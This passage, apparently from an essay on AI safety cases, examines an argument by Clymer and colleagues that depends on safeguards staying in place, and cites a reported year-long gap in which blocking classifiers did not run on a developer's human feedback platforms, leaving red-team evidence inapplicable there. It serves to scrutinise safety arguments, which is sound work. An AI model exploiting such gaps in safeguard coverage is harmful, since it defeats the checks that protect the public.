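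Clymer and colleagues' argument also requires the safeguards to stay in place. Their evidence for this is the developer's commitments and the lack of outsiders able and motivated to remove the safeguards. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Red-team hours measured on the public product would not have applied to them, because the platforms had no blocking classifiers to break.
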